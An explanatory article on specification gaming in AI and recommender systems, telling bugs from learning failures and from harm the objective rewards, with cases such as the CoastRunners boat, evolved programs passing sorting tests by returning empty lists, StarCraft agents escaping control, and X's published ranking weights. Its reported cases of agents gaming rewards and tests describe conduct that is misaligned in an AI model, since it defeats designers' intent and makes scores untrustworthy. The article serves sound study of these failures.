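# Specification gaming in deployed systems: telling bugs from behaviour the objective rewards

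## What specification gaming is and how it differs from a bug

Specification gaming is behaviour by an automated system that follows its instructions as written but defeats its designers' purpose. Many researchers call it reward hacking. It arises in systems built to increase a number, such as recommenders that increase viewing time, pricing software that increases profit, and language models trained to earn high ratings for their answers. When one of these systems does harm, engineers usually look for a bug, a fault that makes the system depart from what its designers specified. Sometimes they find one, but specification gaming can occur without a bug, and in those cases debugging won't stop the harm.

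Suppose a video site's recommender starts to fill some users' feeds with extremist material. One possible cause is a bug. An engineer mistyped the name of a data field, so the filter that should hold back flagged videos never runs. Another is a learning failure, in which the program is correct but has not found the behaviour its objective rewards most. The recommender has little data on users of this kind and has settled on videos they mostly click away from, when other videos would have kept them watching. It is also possible that the filter runs, the data are plentiful, and these users do watch longer when the site shows them extremist videos, in which case the harm comes from an objective that rewards watch time.

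All three feeds could look the same to a user, but they need different repairs. Correcting the field name fixes the bug, and more data may fix the learning failure. If the objective rewards the harm, more data will probably make it worse, and someone has to change the objective. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, presents social media as a real case of this last kind. It says that disinformation and extremist content can be highly engaging for certain users, so a model trained for engagement learns to serve them. The incentive alone does not prove that this has happened on particular platforms.

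### From what people want to what the system does

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise. Optimisation is the search for whatever raises it. In machine learning, a training program usually does this by repeatedly making small changes to the model's internal numbers to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and the system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

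A reward for moving a mug is a proxy for a clean house, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the thing people care about. Designers often have little choice but to use a proxy. Dharna and colleagues point out that the real goal may be too hard to state precisely, like a suitably polite tone of conversation, or the system may reach it so rarely that rewarding it alone would teach the system nothing. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has made much of its progress on tasks where a good enough proxy was easy to find, such as the number of training images a model mislabels.

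People want something from a system and write a specification, which is everything that defines success for it: the objective, the weights on its parts and the constraints. Programmers turn the specification into code, and training then produces the behaviour that users see. Specification gaming is possible when the specification leaves out part of what people wanted, because a system can then follow it perfectly and still do harm. A bug is a mismatch between the specification and the code. A learning failure occurs when the code matches the specification but training stops short of the behaviour that would score best.

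Rudner and Toner use a shorter version that distinguishes the "ideal specification" (what the designer wants), the "design specification" (the proxy the designer builds in) and the "revealed specification" (what the system does once deployed). The scheme is handy, but it has no separate category for the code. A bug and a learning failure therefore both appear as a gap between the design and revealed specifications, even though anyone repairing the system needs to tell them apart.

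*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential research agenda, also sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong. In some cases, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In others, the designer has a way to judge results correctly but can't use it often enough. In a third group, the objective is right but the system learns badly, from poor data or with too weak a model. The paper describes a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", which provides a useful test. For the video site, the test is to imagine that training went on until the recommender predicted every user's viewing time exactly. If the extremist videos would then drop out of the feed, the system had learned badly, but if they would stay or multiply, the fault is in the objective or the code that computes it.

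### The boat that circled for points

The best-known illustration involves an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the case. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

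Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

Nothing in that account suggests a bug, since the game counted points according to its rules. The agent didn't fail to learn in any ordinary sense either, because it found a way to score more points than it could by finishing the course. The mistake was assuming that points stood for racing. Dharna and colleagues add that nobody could have seen this from the scoring rule alone. If the targets had been laid out a little differently, or there had been no lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle under the same rule. An objective that is harmless in one setting can therefore do damage in another,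 even when the code is unchanged.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues explain it with an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has cleaned more, so bleach use seems a fair measure of cleaning. But a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The measure tracked the goal only while nothing was optimizing for the measure, a point that theorists have since turned into formal results.

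### Where the term comes from

Specification gaming was observed before it had that name. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by copying them, varying them and keeping those that score best on a "fitness function". Two of its categories fall close to the line between gaming and bugs. "Misspecified fitness functions" includes a repair program that had to mend faulty sorting software. The tests worked as written but checked too little. They checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so the repair program passed by making the software return an empty list every time. "Unintended debugging" includes a 1997 attempt to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions scored well because of an arithmetic error in the simulator.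 They applied so much force that the figure grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

Amodei and colleagues had used "reward hacking" for both sorts of case. They defined it as a solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They also counted an agent that exploits a memory error in the code that computes its reward, because from the agent's perspective the error is part of the environment. Training reinforces behaviour that earns reward, even when the reward comes from a bug.

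A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) made the distinction more precise, using a set of small test environments that included a problem called "reward gaming". Each environment had a reward that the agent could see and a hidden performance measure that recorded what the designers wanted. The paper classed a problem as one of specification if the two differed and one of robustness if they agreed. This method works in a laboratory because the experimenters can write down both quantities, but the operator of a recommender has no such hidden measure to consult.

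The current term dates from April 2018, when Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind merged several collections of examples into *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her definition covered any system that "literally satisfies the stated objective" but fails to solve the problem as its designer intended, so it included evolved programs as well as reinforcement learning. She admitted that the category was somewhat vague, but limited it to "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which excludes learning failures.

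By April 2020 the list had grown to about 60 examples. The article that became the standard account is *Specification gaming*, written for DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020). They attributed the behaviour to a misstated task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They argued that better algorithms can make gaming more likely, because they can find intricate loopholes that a poor one may miss. They also counted the training environment as part of the "task specification", so a simulated robot that slides along the ground by exploiting faulty physics is gaming its specification too, because its designer wrongly assumed that the physics were sound. More recently, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for deployment.

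### Flawed rewards and faulty environments

Under the broad reading, some things any engineer would call bugs count as gaming. Dharna and colleagues, whose 26 stories from across machine learning form a sequel to the 2018 collection, therefore divide reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well but does badly at the goal behind the scoring rules. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has glitches or gaps that let the agent bypass the task. The first kind generally requires a new reward, while the second usually requires bug fixes or rules that the designers had left unstated. They concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task.

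The line between faulty environments and flawed rewards is fuzzy, and Dharna and colleagues classify one of their cases by how it was fixed. Researchers were training agents to command army units in the strategy game StarCraft II, and saw the rewards rise as hoped. When they watched the agents play, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area that the training software controlled. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. Because the researchers fixed this by changing the software's boundary rules, Dharna and colleagues file the case under faulty environments. They say it would have gone under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

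For a deployed system, it is more useful to ask what would happen if the code did exactly what the written specification says. If the harmful behaviour would still score well, the specification rewards it; otherwise there is a bug, even if the system has learned to exploit it skilfully. The boat would still circle, so its specification rewards circling, but the braking controller would lose its perfect score, so its behaviour depends on a bug. The StarCraft case has no clear answer because nobody seems to have specified whether units could leave the area, and many real specifications have similar gaps.

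Some philosophers would object that bugs and bad specifications are the same kind of thing. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) separate "dysfunction" from "misfunction". An item dysfunctions when it does its job less well than others of its type, as a worn starter motor does. It misfunctions when it does its job but has an avoidable, unwanted side effect, such as a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. They argue that software cannot dysfunction, because every copy has the same design and no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware fails. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy adds them flawlessly. What people call software malfunctions are therefore typically design errors.

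That conclusion seems to remove the distinction between a bug and a badly chosen objective, but the same paper offers a way to tell them apart. It describes software as passing through levels, from specification to algorithm to code to execution, and separates whether an algorithm satisfies its specification from whether the specification fulfils its author's intention. The program that adds does not satisfy its specification, whereas the boat's training satisfied a specification that did not match what its developers intended. de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that blaming every failure on design presupposes "complete control" by the people who make software. In a summary on the website Understanding Software (2025), they say that questions about what failed, and who could have anticipated it, generally have no single clear answer. They are discussing conventional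 software, but their warning applies at least as well to trained systems, where developers choose an objective and some data and leave the behaviour to optimisation.

### Designed is not the same as intended

Behaviour is designed, as the term is used here, if the specification rewards it, even if nobody wanted it. It is intended if the designers wanted it. "Gaming" means behaviour that is designed but unintended, such as the boat's circling. Whether behaviour counts as gaming therefore depends on somebody's purpose, and can change when that purpose changes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent finding a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can reach a high score.

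Many results are neither intended nor unexpected. Floridi and colleagues give the example of exhaust fumes, which car makers don't aim to produce but know their cars will emit. People don't say that such a car is malfunctioning, but they would say so of an oven that scorches the kitchen floor, because other ovens cook without doing so. Floridi and colleagues base the distinction on whether the harm could be avoided at comparable cost and usefulness, and they expect the judgment about polluting cars to change as clean ones become widely available. By the same reasoning, harm from an engagement-driven feed may be considered a side effect rather than a malfunction until somebody builds a feed that serves the same function without it.

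If managers at the video site learn from their own data that extremist videos account for part of the rise in viewing time, and they keep the objective, the recommender's behaviour is no longer specification gaming, even if the software hasn't changed. The managers have knowingly accepted that behaviour, so the conflict is now between the company and the people its product affects.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, press this point against the 2016 agenda, which defines an accident as harm that departs from what a designer had in mind. That framing, they argue, assumes benevolent designers, when a reward that benefits the operator is sometimes inherently harmful to others. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led subscribers to sue over the exposure of their private records. More accurate recommendations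 were exactly what Netflix wanted. United States law gives video records unusually strong protection, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without it. (Courts sort defective products by categories of their own, which do not line up neatly with these.)

Rudner and Toner also accept that a well-specified system can do harm if its designer is malicious or merely indifferent. Yet when they call social media a case of misspecification, they say that the ideal would "presumably" be to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. Their classification depends largely on the companies wanting to avoid radicalisation, which nobody can tell from the recommender's behaviour. The evidence for or against this is in internal memos and launch decisions that outsiders seldom see.

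## Establishing what a deployed system is rewarded for

Deciding whether a harmful feed follows its specification requires knowing what the specification rewards. This was easy for the boat in CoastRunners because the game kept a single score. A deployed recommender has several layers of objectives, and outsiders can usually see only some of them.

### From predictions to the company's goal

When someone opens a social media app, machine-learning models in the system's lowest layer estimate how likely that person is to like, reply to, share or report each candidate post. Training rewards these models only for accuracy, so a model gets as much credit for correctly predicting an angry reply as for correctly predicting a like.

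A formula then combines the predictions into a ranking score, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. The weights determine how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted like.

Engineers keep proposing changes to the models and the formula, and the company tests them in experiments on users. The launch metric is the measure that decides whether a change stays. The choice of metric can reverse that decision, as an experiment in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, shows. For eight days in January 2021, a large video-sharing platform stopped recommending certain very popular creators to a tenth of its users, while another tenth served as a control group. The same recommender ranked videos for both groups. Users in the first group spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos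 of their own. A platform would reject this change if it judged by watch time and keep it if it judged by uploads, and nobody could tell from the ranking code which measure it used.

The company's goal sits above the launch metric. The platform in that experiment earns money mainly from advertising, but eight days is too short to show how a change will affect revenue over several years, so the company needs a quicker measure. Each layer is a proxy for the one above it, and harm can arise at any layer. A feed may fill with hostile posts because a model overestimates how many people will reply to them, or because the estimates are right and the formula rewards replies heavily.

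Pricing software has similar layers. A model predicts how many units a shop will sell at each price, and a rule picks the price with the best predicted result. Suppose an item costs the shop $6, and the model predicts 100 sales at $10 and 75 at $12. Revenue would be $1,000 at the lower price and $900 at the higher one, but profit would be $400 and $450. A program that maximises revenue charges $10, and one that maximises profit charges $12. The shop may judge the software by a third measure, such as total profit in a trial across several branches, and its owners may care most about market share. A customer who sees the $12 price can't tell whether the program is maximising profit or maximising revenue with an inflated forecast of demand at that price.

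### Twitter's formula

Published code is the strongest evidence of how a system ranks, because it can include the formula itself. Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. No major social media platform had published its engagement formula before, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, reports that Twitter's main ranking model predicted 15 kinds of engagement. It and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) both give the weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

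Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. Ignoring the other predictions, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. The same user has a 2% chance of liking a provocative political remark and a 4% chance of replying, so the remark scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.55. The remark ranks well above the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The reply term counts friendly and angry replies equally.

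Narayanan points out that the code Twitter released didn't include the formula. Twitter adjusted the weights often, so it stored them separately and had to publish them separately too. It withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, which meant outsiders couldn't run the system to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. It also withheld the code for training the models that detect most kinds of rule-breaking content.

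Even published weights may differ from the ones a user gets. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a feature in the older Twitter repository that can multiply the weights by a random factor that varies by user and day. The feature is off by default in the public code, but a company can change such defaults on its own servers.

### What X has published since

X released a new version of its algorithm's source code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new prediction model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from X's Grok language model. A copy of the project's description, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, shows that the final score was still a weighted combination of predicted engagement. However, the release left out those weights, as did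 a May release examined in Hello AI's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January code was of little use for understanding how X works.

The numbers returned on 13 August 2026, when X published its ranking configuration along with the code it uses to train and run the model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article, gives the main weights:

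| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Many readers took this to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained the next day that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, while a 0.01% chance of a report subtracts about 0.023, so the large weight has a fairly modest effect.

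A weight reflects both how rare an action is and how much X values it, so the fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 is hard to interpret. X may have decided that replies matter less, or the new model may produce higher reply predictions that need less amplification.

The sum is also only part of the specification. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes several adjustments. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and it raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. With the basic August weights, the holiday photograph would score 0.10 and the political remark 0.21. But if the friends follow each other and a stranger wrote the remark, the photograph scores 0.25 and the remark about 0.16, so the photograph ranks higher.

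In 2023, Twitter's formula apparently didn't include dwell time, the time a user spends looking at a post. Narayanan welcomed this, arguing that rewarding dwell time would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 configuration gives 0.004 points for each predicted second of dwell time, so JOPR calculates that 125 predicted seconds carry as much weight as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to predict more accurately how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X hadn't explained how much these predictions would count.

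The latest numbers come from a single user, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread posted after 24 November 2026. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, and by these numbers the penalty for "not interested" has fallen relative to a like since August, from about 86 to 1 to about 79 to 1. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight for a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708.

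Mick also found that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's notes, labelled posts lose their points for predicted replies, which would close a loophole in the formula. However, the public code doesn't include the final switch that applies the rule, and Mick could only guess that it was on.

X's weights are public again, but outsiders can't confirm that X uses them. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* raised this doubt within days of the August release. Musk had promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until they do, the published weights are the company's own account of its formula, though a far more detailed one than its competitors offer.

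### Engineering papers and YouTube's change of objective

Companies' engineers also publish papers about their systems, and these often explain why they chose an objective, which code rarely does. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline*, a 2020 paper that released a dataset of 160 million examples, says that "engagement is considered as a proxy for quality", on the grounds that people interact with content if they value it. This assumption can fail because people also reply to things they dislike, such as a provocative remark. The paper names four actions to predict (likes, replies, retweets and quote tweets) but doesn't give the weights Twitter put on them.

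In 2012, YouTube changed the objective of its recommender from clicks to watch time. Under the old objective, a video with a misleading title could do well even if most viewers left within seconds. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a 2016 paper by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, says that ranking by clicks tended to promote clickbait and that watch time was a better measure of engagement. The engineers trained their ranking model to estimate how many minutes of viewing each recommendation would bring.

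If YouTube showed two videos to 100 people each, ten people might click on the first and leave after 30 seconds, for a total of five minutes of viewing. Four might click on the second and stay for five minutes, for a total of 20. YouTube's old objective, views, favours the first video, while its new one, watch time, favours the second. The system was working as designed when it promoted clickbait, so removing the clickbait took a new objective. Cristos Goodrow, a senior YouTube engineer, later wrote that views dropped immediately after the switch. If YouTube had still judged its experiments by views, it would presumably have abandoned the change.

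Papers also have limits as evidence, because they describe a system as it was at the time of writing and companies decide what their engineers may publish. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, could report exact effects on watch time and uploads, but they had to call their partner "Platform V" and alter its screenshots to hide its identity.

### Internal documents and outside audits

Internal documents are less reliable than code as a guide to the exact formula, because a memo may describe a proposal that nobody adopted or weights that engineers have since replaced. But they are often the best evidence of the launch metric and the company's goal. They can show which number an experiment had to raise and what managers knew when they approved a change, as with the leaked documents about Facebook's 2018 ranking change and those from the Meta litigation. Outsiders usually get these documents through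 a leak or a lawsuit, and whoever selects them is trying to support a case, so they may see a genuine, damning memo but no record of the meeting at which managers rejected its advice.

Outside audits don't need the company's cooperation. Researchers create test accounts or recruit users, record what the system shows them and look for patterns. They study the feed people receive, which may differ from what the published code would produce. An outside audit can find harm that nobody at the company has looked for, but it gives the weakest evidence about objectives because researchers see only the system's output.

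The way researchers set up test accounts limits what an audit can find. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) studied how Twitter recommended accounts to follow around the 2022 US midterm elections. Its test accounts followed other accounts but never liked, shared or replied to anything, partly to avoid spreading election misinformation. The audit therefore couldn't show how recommendations respond to those actions.

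Audits with real users can better measure what people value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. This error could come from the prediction models, the weights, or a launch metric that favours outrage, and it is hard to tell which from an audit of the feed.

### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Some people would say this investigation is unnecessary. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, coined the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought observed results were a better starting point for understanding an organisation than its declared good intentions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that "the machine is never broken" and that its results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

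Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, objects to the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. If the maxim were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone but fails because cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a by-product of transport. Assistant Village Idiot's *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes a passage in which Alexander adds that people use the maxim for cynical claims, such as that police who solve few crimes must be there to tolerate crime, and never for obvious truths, such as that airlines exist to fly people around.

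Many readers defended a weaker version of the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). They said that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it is succeeding at another purpose that matters more to the people in charge. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that this was worth considering, but objected that the original wording treats it as the only explanation. Other readers replied in the blog's comments that systems have several purposes, which often conflict. A grocer may stock less tasty fruit because it survives the journey better, without wanting customers to have worse fruit.

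The weaker version of Beer's maxim is more useful for software. Taken literally, the maxim would erase the differences between a bug, a learning failure and designed behaviour, since each is something the system does. Alexander's hospital resembles a learning failure, in that it pursues the right goal with limited success. But a hospital has no formula that defines its purpose, whereas a recommender has a ranking formula that somebody at the company can look up. Beer's word "purpose" covers both what the formula rewards and what the managers want, which are separate questions.

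### What behaviour alone can establish

A system's behaviour can show that harm is happening and, if researchers vary one input at a time, what triggers it. It can also be evidence against a hypothesis about the system's objective. For example, if a recommender with plenty of data keeps promoting videos that viewers abandon within seconds over ones they would watch to the end, it probably isn't maximising watch time.

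Working backwards to the objective itself is much harder. Suppose an auditor knew the predictions for the photograph and the political remark, and saw the remark ranked first. If only likes and replies counted, the auditor could infer that a reply has more than about 2.7 times the weight of a like. Twitter's ratios of 27 to 1 in 2023 and 10 to 1 in August 2026 both fit that result. More comparisons would narrow the range, but the auditor could never recover the actual weights, because doubling all of them leaves the order of the feed unchanged. Real auditors don't know the predictions either, so they can't rule out that the remark came first because the model overestimated the chance of a reply, which would be a learning failure.

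Behaviour is even weaker evidence of what the company wants. If a harmful pattern lasts for years, managers may accept it, but they may also be unaware of it or have found no workable alternative.

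## Checking whether the code departs from its specification

Once investigators know what a system is supposed to reward, they can check whether the running code does something else. Reading all the code of a large recommender is rarely practical, so engineers can work backwards from the harm. They check whether the harm began with a release and whether it stops when they reverse that release. They also test their measurements on two identical groups of users. Finally, they fix the suspected fault and see whether the objective rises or falls.

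### Releases and reversals

A release is any change to the running system, such as new code, a retrained model or a new weight in the ranking formula. If complaints about extremist videos start on a Tuesday and the video site released a new version on Monday night, that release is the first cause to suspect. The evidence is stronger if only a tenth of users got the new version and the harm appeared only among them.

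Timing can identify the change responsible but not what is wrong with it, because a new objective can start a harm as abruptly as a mistyped field name. YouTube's views dropped suddenly after it switched to watch time, although the new code was doing what the engineers wanted.

If the harm stops after engineers reverse the release, the release probably caused it. But users don't always return to their old habits straight away. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a 47-day experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, after which the two groups of users kept searching at different rates until about the third week. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and three months later those users had still not fully returned to their earlier habits. An engineer who reversed that release and checked after a week could easily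 have concluded that something else caused the harm.

### Two identical groups

Comparing users who have a change with users who don't is useful only if the company measures both groups correctly. Engineers check this with an A/A test, in which they split users at random into two groups, give both the same version, and compare them. Any difference must come from chance or from a fault in how the company assigns users to groups, records what they do or analyses the results. At the usual threshold, chance alone makes about 5% of these comparisons look significant. Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding problems and recommend running it continuously.

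Some systems have false alarm rates well above 5%. *Beyond Normality* (2025) cites A/A tests by Kohavi and Longbotham in which the rate reached 30%. Faulty code can cause this, but so can a few customers who spend far more than everyone else, because their spending makes the standard statistical formulas inaccurate.

Engineers also have to allow for the number of comparisons they make. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) compared two groups on eight measures of their pre-experiment behaviour, and repeated the comparison on each of the experiment's nine days as more users joined. That made 72 tests, three or four of which would be expected to look significant by chance even if nothing were wrong.

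Counting the users in each group can sometimes reveal a measurement fault that an A/A test can't detect because only the change being tested triggers it. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that lengthened a slideshow on Microsoft's MSN home page from 12 slides to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, but the group with the longer slideshow also contained fewer users than it should have. The extra slides had made some users so active that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed their data. After the team corrected the filter, the experiment showed a large increase in engagement.

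Groups can also differ because an optimiser is working as designed. When an advertiser tests two ads on Meta's platforms, the delivery system chooses which people see each one. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) analysed a sample of 181,890 such tests. Where advertisers had asked for conversions, such as purchases, 32% of the comparisons between the two audiences were significant at the 5% level. A system that targets likely buyers can produce that imbalance without any bug, because different ads appeal to different people.

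A fault in one group can also affect the other. In *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search via Query-Randomized Experiments*, Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023) explain that search rankings often learn from all users' clicks together. If a faulty version leads one group to click on a poor product, that product may rise in the other group's results too, and the comparison will understate the harm. A fault that reaches everyone, such as a filter that never runs, won't show up in an A/A test because both groups get the same bad feed.

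### What the fix does to the objective

For the last check, engineers repair the suspected fault for some users and compare their results with everyone else's. The repair should usually raise the objective. If a bug made the video site's recommender misread people's language settings, fixing it would give them videos they could understand, and they would watch for longer.

Suppose instead that the engineers fix the filter for flagged videos and watch time falls. The bug was real, but the flagged videos were earning watch time, so the objective will still favour any similar videos that the filter misses. If the engineers find no bug, and watch time falls whenever they withhold extremist videos, the harm is designed behaviour.

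With a learning failure, the objective rises as the system gets more data. Dmitriev and colleagues note that a new recommender may raise engagement only gradually, as it gathers information about users. Engineers can follow the results day by day, or start the new model with existing data. If the harm shrinks as the objective rises, poor learning is the likely explanation.

| Check | Bug | Learning failure | Designed behaviour |
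|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm begin with a release? | Usually, but a fault can lie dormant for years | Often, with a new model or an unfamiliar group of users | Sometimes, with a new objective or a model that optimises better |
| Does it stop when engineers reverse the release? | Usually, though users may take weeks to recover | Yes, if the old model had learned more | Only if the release changed the objective or how well the system pursues it |
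| Do two identical groups differ? | Yes, if the fault is in assigning or measuring users; no, if it affects everyone alike | Not beyond chance | Not beyond chance |
| What happens to the objective after a fix? | It usually rises, but falls if the fault was earning score | It rises with more data or training | There is no fault to fix, and suppressing the harm lowers it |

### Facebook's ranking failure

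In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The company's system was supposed to demote, or rank lower, posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation. Instead it was spreading them, and views of these posts rose by as much as 30%. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which drew on a leaked internal report, says that the engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until the engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During that time the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

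This was a bug, since Facebook's specification called for demotion and the code didn't carry it out. But the results of the usual checks would have been confusing. According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so a search of that month's releases would have missed it. And because the surges faded by themselves, reversing an unrelated release just before a surge faded could have seemed to fix the problem.

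How much harm the bug did is unclear. According to the internal report, it exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Facebook's parent company, Meta, said in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem. It said the bug had affected very few views because most posts don't qualify for demotion. Both statements could be true if the bug was present in half of all views but few of those involved a post that Facebook wanted to demote.

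In *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, Carpenter (2022) complained that Meta gave no data to support its claim. Outsiders had little chance of checking the claim. Protocol pointed out that Meta had stopped accepting new users for CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track popular posts. Meta's regular reports on rule-breaking content wouldn't have helped much either, since a rise in violent posts might have come from the war in Ukraine.

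Meta spokesperson Joe Osborne told The Verge that the failures had coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", but didn't say which metrics. If they included engagement, the fix lowered a number that the ranking formula rewards. That would fit Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 explanation of why Facebook demotes some posts. The company's chief executive wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. The objective may therefore explain why the posts spread so widely once the bug had stopped Facebook from demoting them.

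Fixing a bug may therefore leave much of a harm in place. On 26 February 2025, violent videos suddenly filled some users' feeds in Reels, the short-video section of Meta's Instagram. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reported that Meta had fixed an "error" but gave no details of it. A later CBS News investigation found that such videos were still easy to reach. Gambling sites and other advertisers that Meta had banned were paying gore pages to carry their promotions. The error explains the sudden surge, but the fix didn't address the payments that sustained the steady supply.

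Outsiders can occasionally test for a bug. In January 2026, days after TikTok's American business changed owners, some creators saw zero views on their videos and users suspected censorship. The company blamed a power outage at a data centre, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). Some direct messages were also failing to arrive. According to the Daily Dot, a reporter found that TikTok was blocking many one-word messages, including "test", but delivering sentences containing the same words. A political filter would be unlikely to work that way, so the blocking looked like a fault.

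### When a bug looks like success

The check on the objective can mislead if the company is using the wrong measure. Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and by these numbers the broken version looked very successful.

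This happened because people who didn't find what they wanted searched again. The ordinary results were also so bad that the ads looked relatively useful and attracted more clicks. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

If Bing had tested the repair as a new feature, it would have seen queries per user fall by about 9% and revenue per user by about 23%. A team that judged releases by either metric would have rejected the repair and kept the bad results, even though nobody had designed them.

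To find a better measure, the Bing team broke its monthly query volume into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. "Distinct" means that if someone repeats the same query within half an hour, it counts once.

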